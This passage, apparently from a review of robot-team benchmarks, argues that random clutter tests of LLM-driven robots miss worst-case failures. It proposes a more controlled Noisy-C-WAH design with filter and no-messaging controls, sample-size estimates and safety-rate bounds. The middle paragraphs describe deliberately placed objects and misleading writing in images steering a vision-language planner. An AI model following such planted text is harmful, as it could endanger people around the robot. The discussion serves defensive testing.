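A random clutter test estimates the mean of $L(x)$, the number of steps a team loses to an object and its position, $x$. Someone who wants the robot to fail can look for the $x$ that causes the largest loss, and the mean sets no useful limit on how large that loss can be.

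Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely combinations of object and position. One makes the team fail and lose 200 steps, and the others have no effect. With 20 random dummies per episode, the average loss is 0.4 steps per episode. Ten episodes cover about 200 combinations, so the researcher has a 2% chance of seeing the failure. Someone who knows the harmful combination can cause the failure every time. Running more random episodes makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the worst-case loss of 200 steps.

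SpatialVLA's failures at the highest level of occlusion show how far worst-case performance can fall below the average. Someone who can choose where to put an object can create such a scene deliberately.

Writing on an object adds another risk, because a model that processes images and text together may be influenced by words in the image. Noisy-C-WAH can't test this. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on deliberately difficult images, including some with misleading writing. It found that versions of the image-recognition model CLIP trained for robustness could be even more vulnerable to some of these inputs. The tests used image models, not robots, but they give reason to doubt that robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another.

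A developer who expects objects placed to mislead the robot needs a separate test in which people try to make it fail. Passing that test is no guarantee, because the testers may miss something. Fixed limits on the robot's actions, such as never handling knives, can prevent some harms even when the planner has been misled.

### A stronger test

A better version of Noisy-C-WAH would vary the clutter systematically and record more than steps and distance. Each feature in this table helps to exclude a rival explanation of the result:

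| Feature | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The same episodes in clean and noisy homes | The noisy episodes had harder chores |
| 5, 10, 20 and 40 dummies | One badly placed object caused the loss, whatever the amount of clutter |
| Unrelated objects, related objects and look-alikes | The team did well only because the dummies were easy to reject |
| Dummies in the open and in closed cabinets | The team did well only because it never saw most of them |
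| Dummies that agents can pick up, and others that they can only see | A longer object list caused the loss, not the extra grab options |
| A team with a perfect filter | The dummies made the chore itself longer |
| A team that can't send messages | The agents' messages caused the loss |
| A count of wrong grabs | The agents lost the time by searching rooms in a worse order |
| A record of what each message is about | Communication was unaffected, because the number of messages stayed the same |
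| Time in seconds, including computing time | The team really was faster, because it took fewer steps |
| A count of unsafe acts | The team coped well, because it was fast |
| Enough episodes for confidence intervals | The difference was due to chance |

For the perfect filter, the simulator removes the dummies from the language model's input but leaves them in the home. The pathfinding software still has to know about them so that the agents don't walk into them. If $C$, $F$ and $N$ are the average steps in the clean home, in the noisy home with the filter, and in the noisy home without it, the total loss is

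$$N - C = (F - C) + (N - F).$$

The first part comes from the changed home and the second from how the agents handle the dummies. If the averages are 50, 53 and 62 steps, 3 of the 12 extra steps come from the home and 9 from the agents. Seo and colleagues didn't measure $F$ for REVECA, so a reader can't divide its loss this way.

The team without messages has to be tested in homes with and without dummy objects, because it may be slower even when there are none. If dummy objects add 12 steps with messages and 7 without, communication accounts for 5 of the 12. If they add 12 either way, messages probably aren't the main problem.

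Comparing two losses takes more episodes than measuring one. If each loss varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 15 steps, and the two vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 21. Estimating the average difference to within five steps then takes about 72 episodes. These should include new homes and goals, since repeating C-WAH's ten episodes would mostly give more precise results for the same ten cases.

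Testing every combination of features would take many more episodes, so the researcher could start from one standard noisy condition and change one feature at a time. That gives 12 conditions of 72 episodes each, or 864 episodes in total. At the 46,300 tokens that REVECA used per clean episode, the test would use at least 40 million tokens.

Rare accidents need larger samples still. If a team commits no unsafe act in $n$ independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on its rate of episodes with such an act is

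$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a system has no failures in a clutter test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 26% for 10 independent episodes, 4% for 72 and 1% for 300. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it doesn't cover objects someone has chosen in order to cause harm.

The researcher could then run some of the same episodes with two physical robots, in clean and cluttered rooms. The comparison should use averages over repeated runs, because a single physical run may differ greatly from the simulated one. If clutter lowers the physical team's performance far more than the simulated team's, the researcher can give the simulated agents camera images instead of object names to find out how much of the gap comes from recognizing objects.
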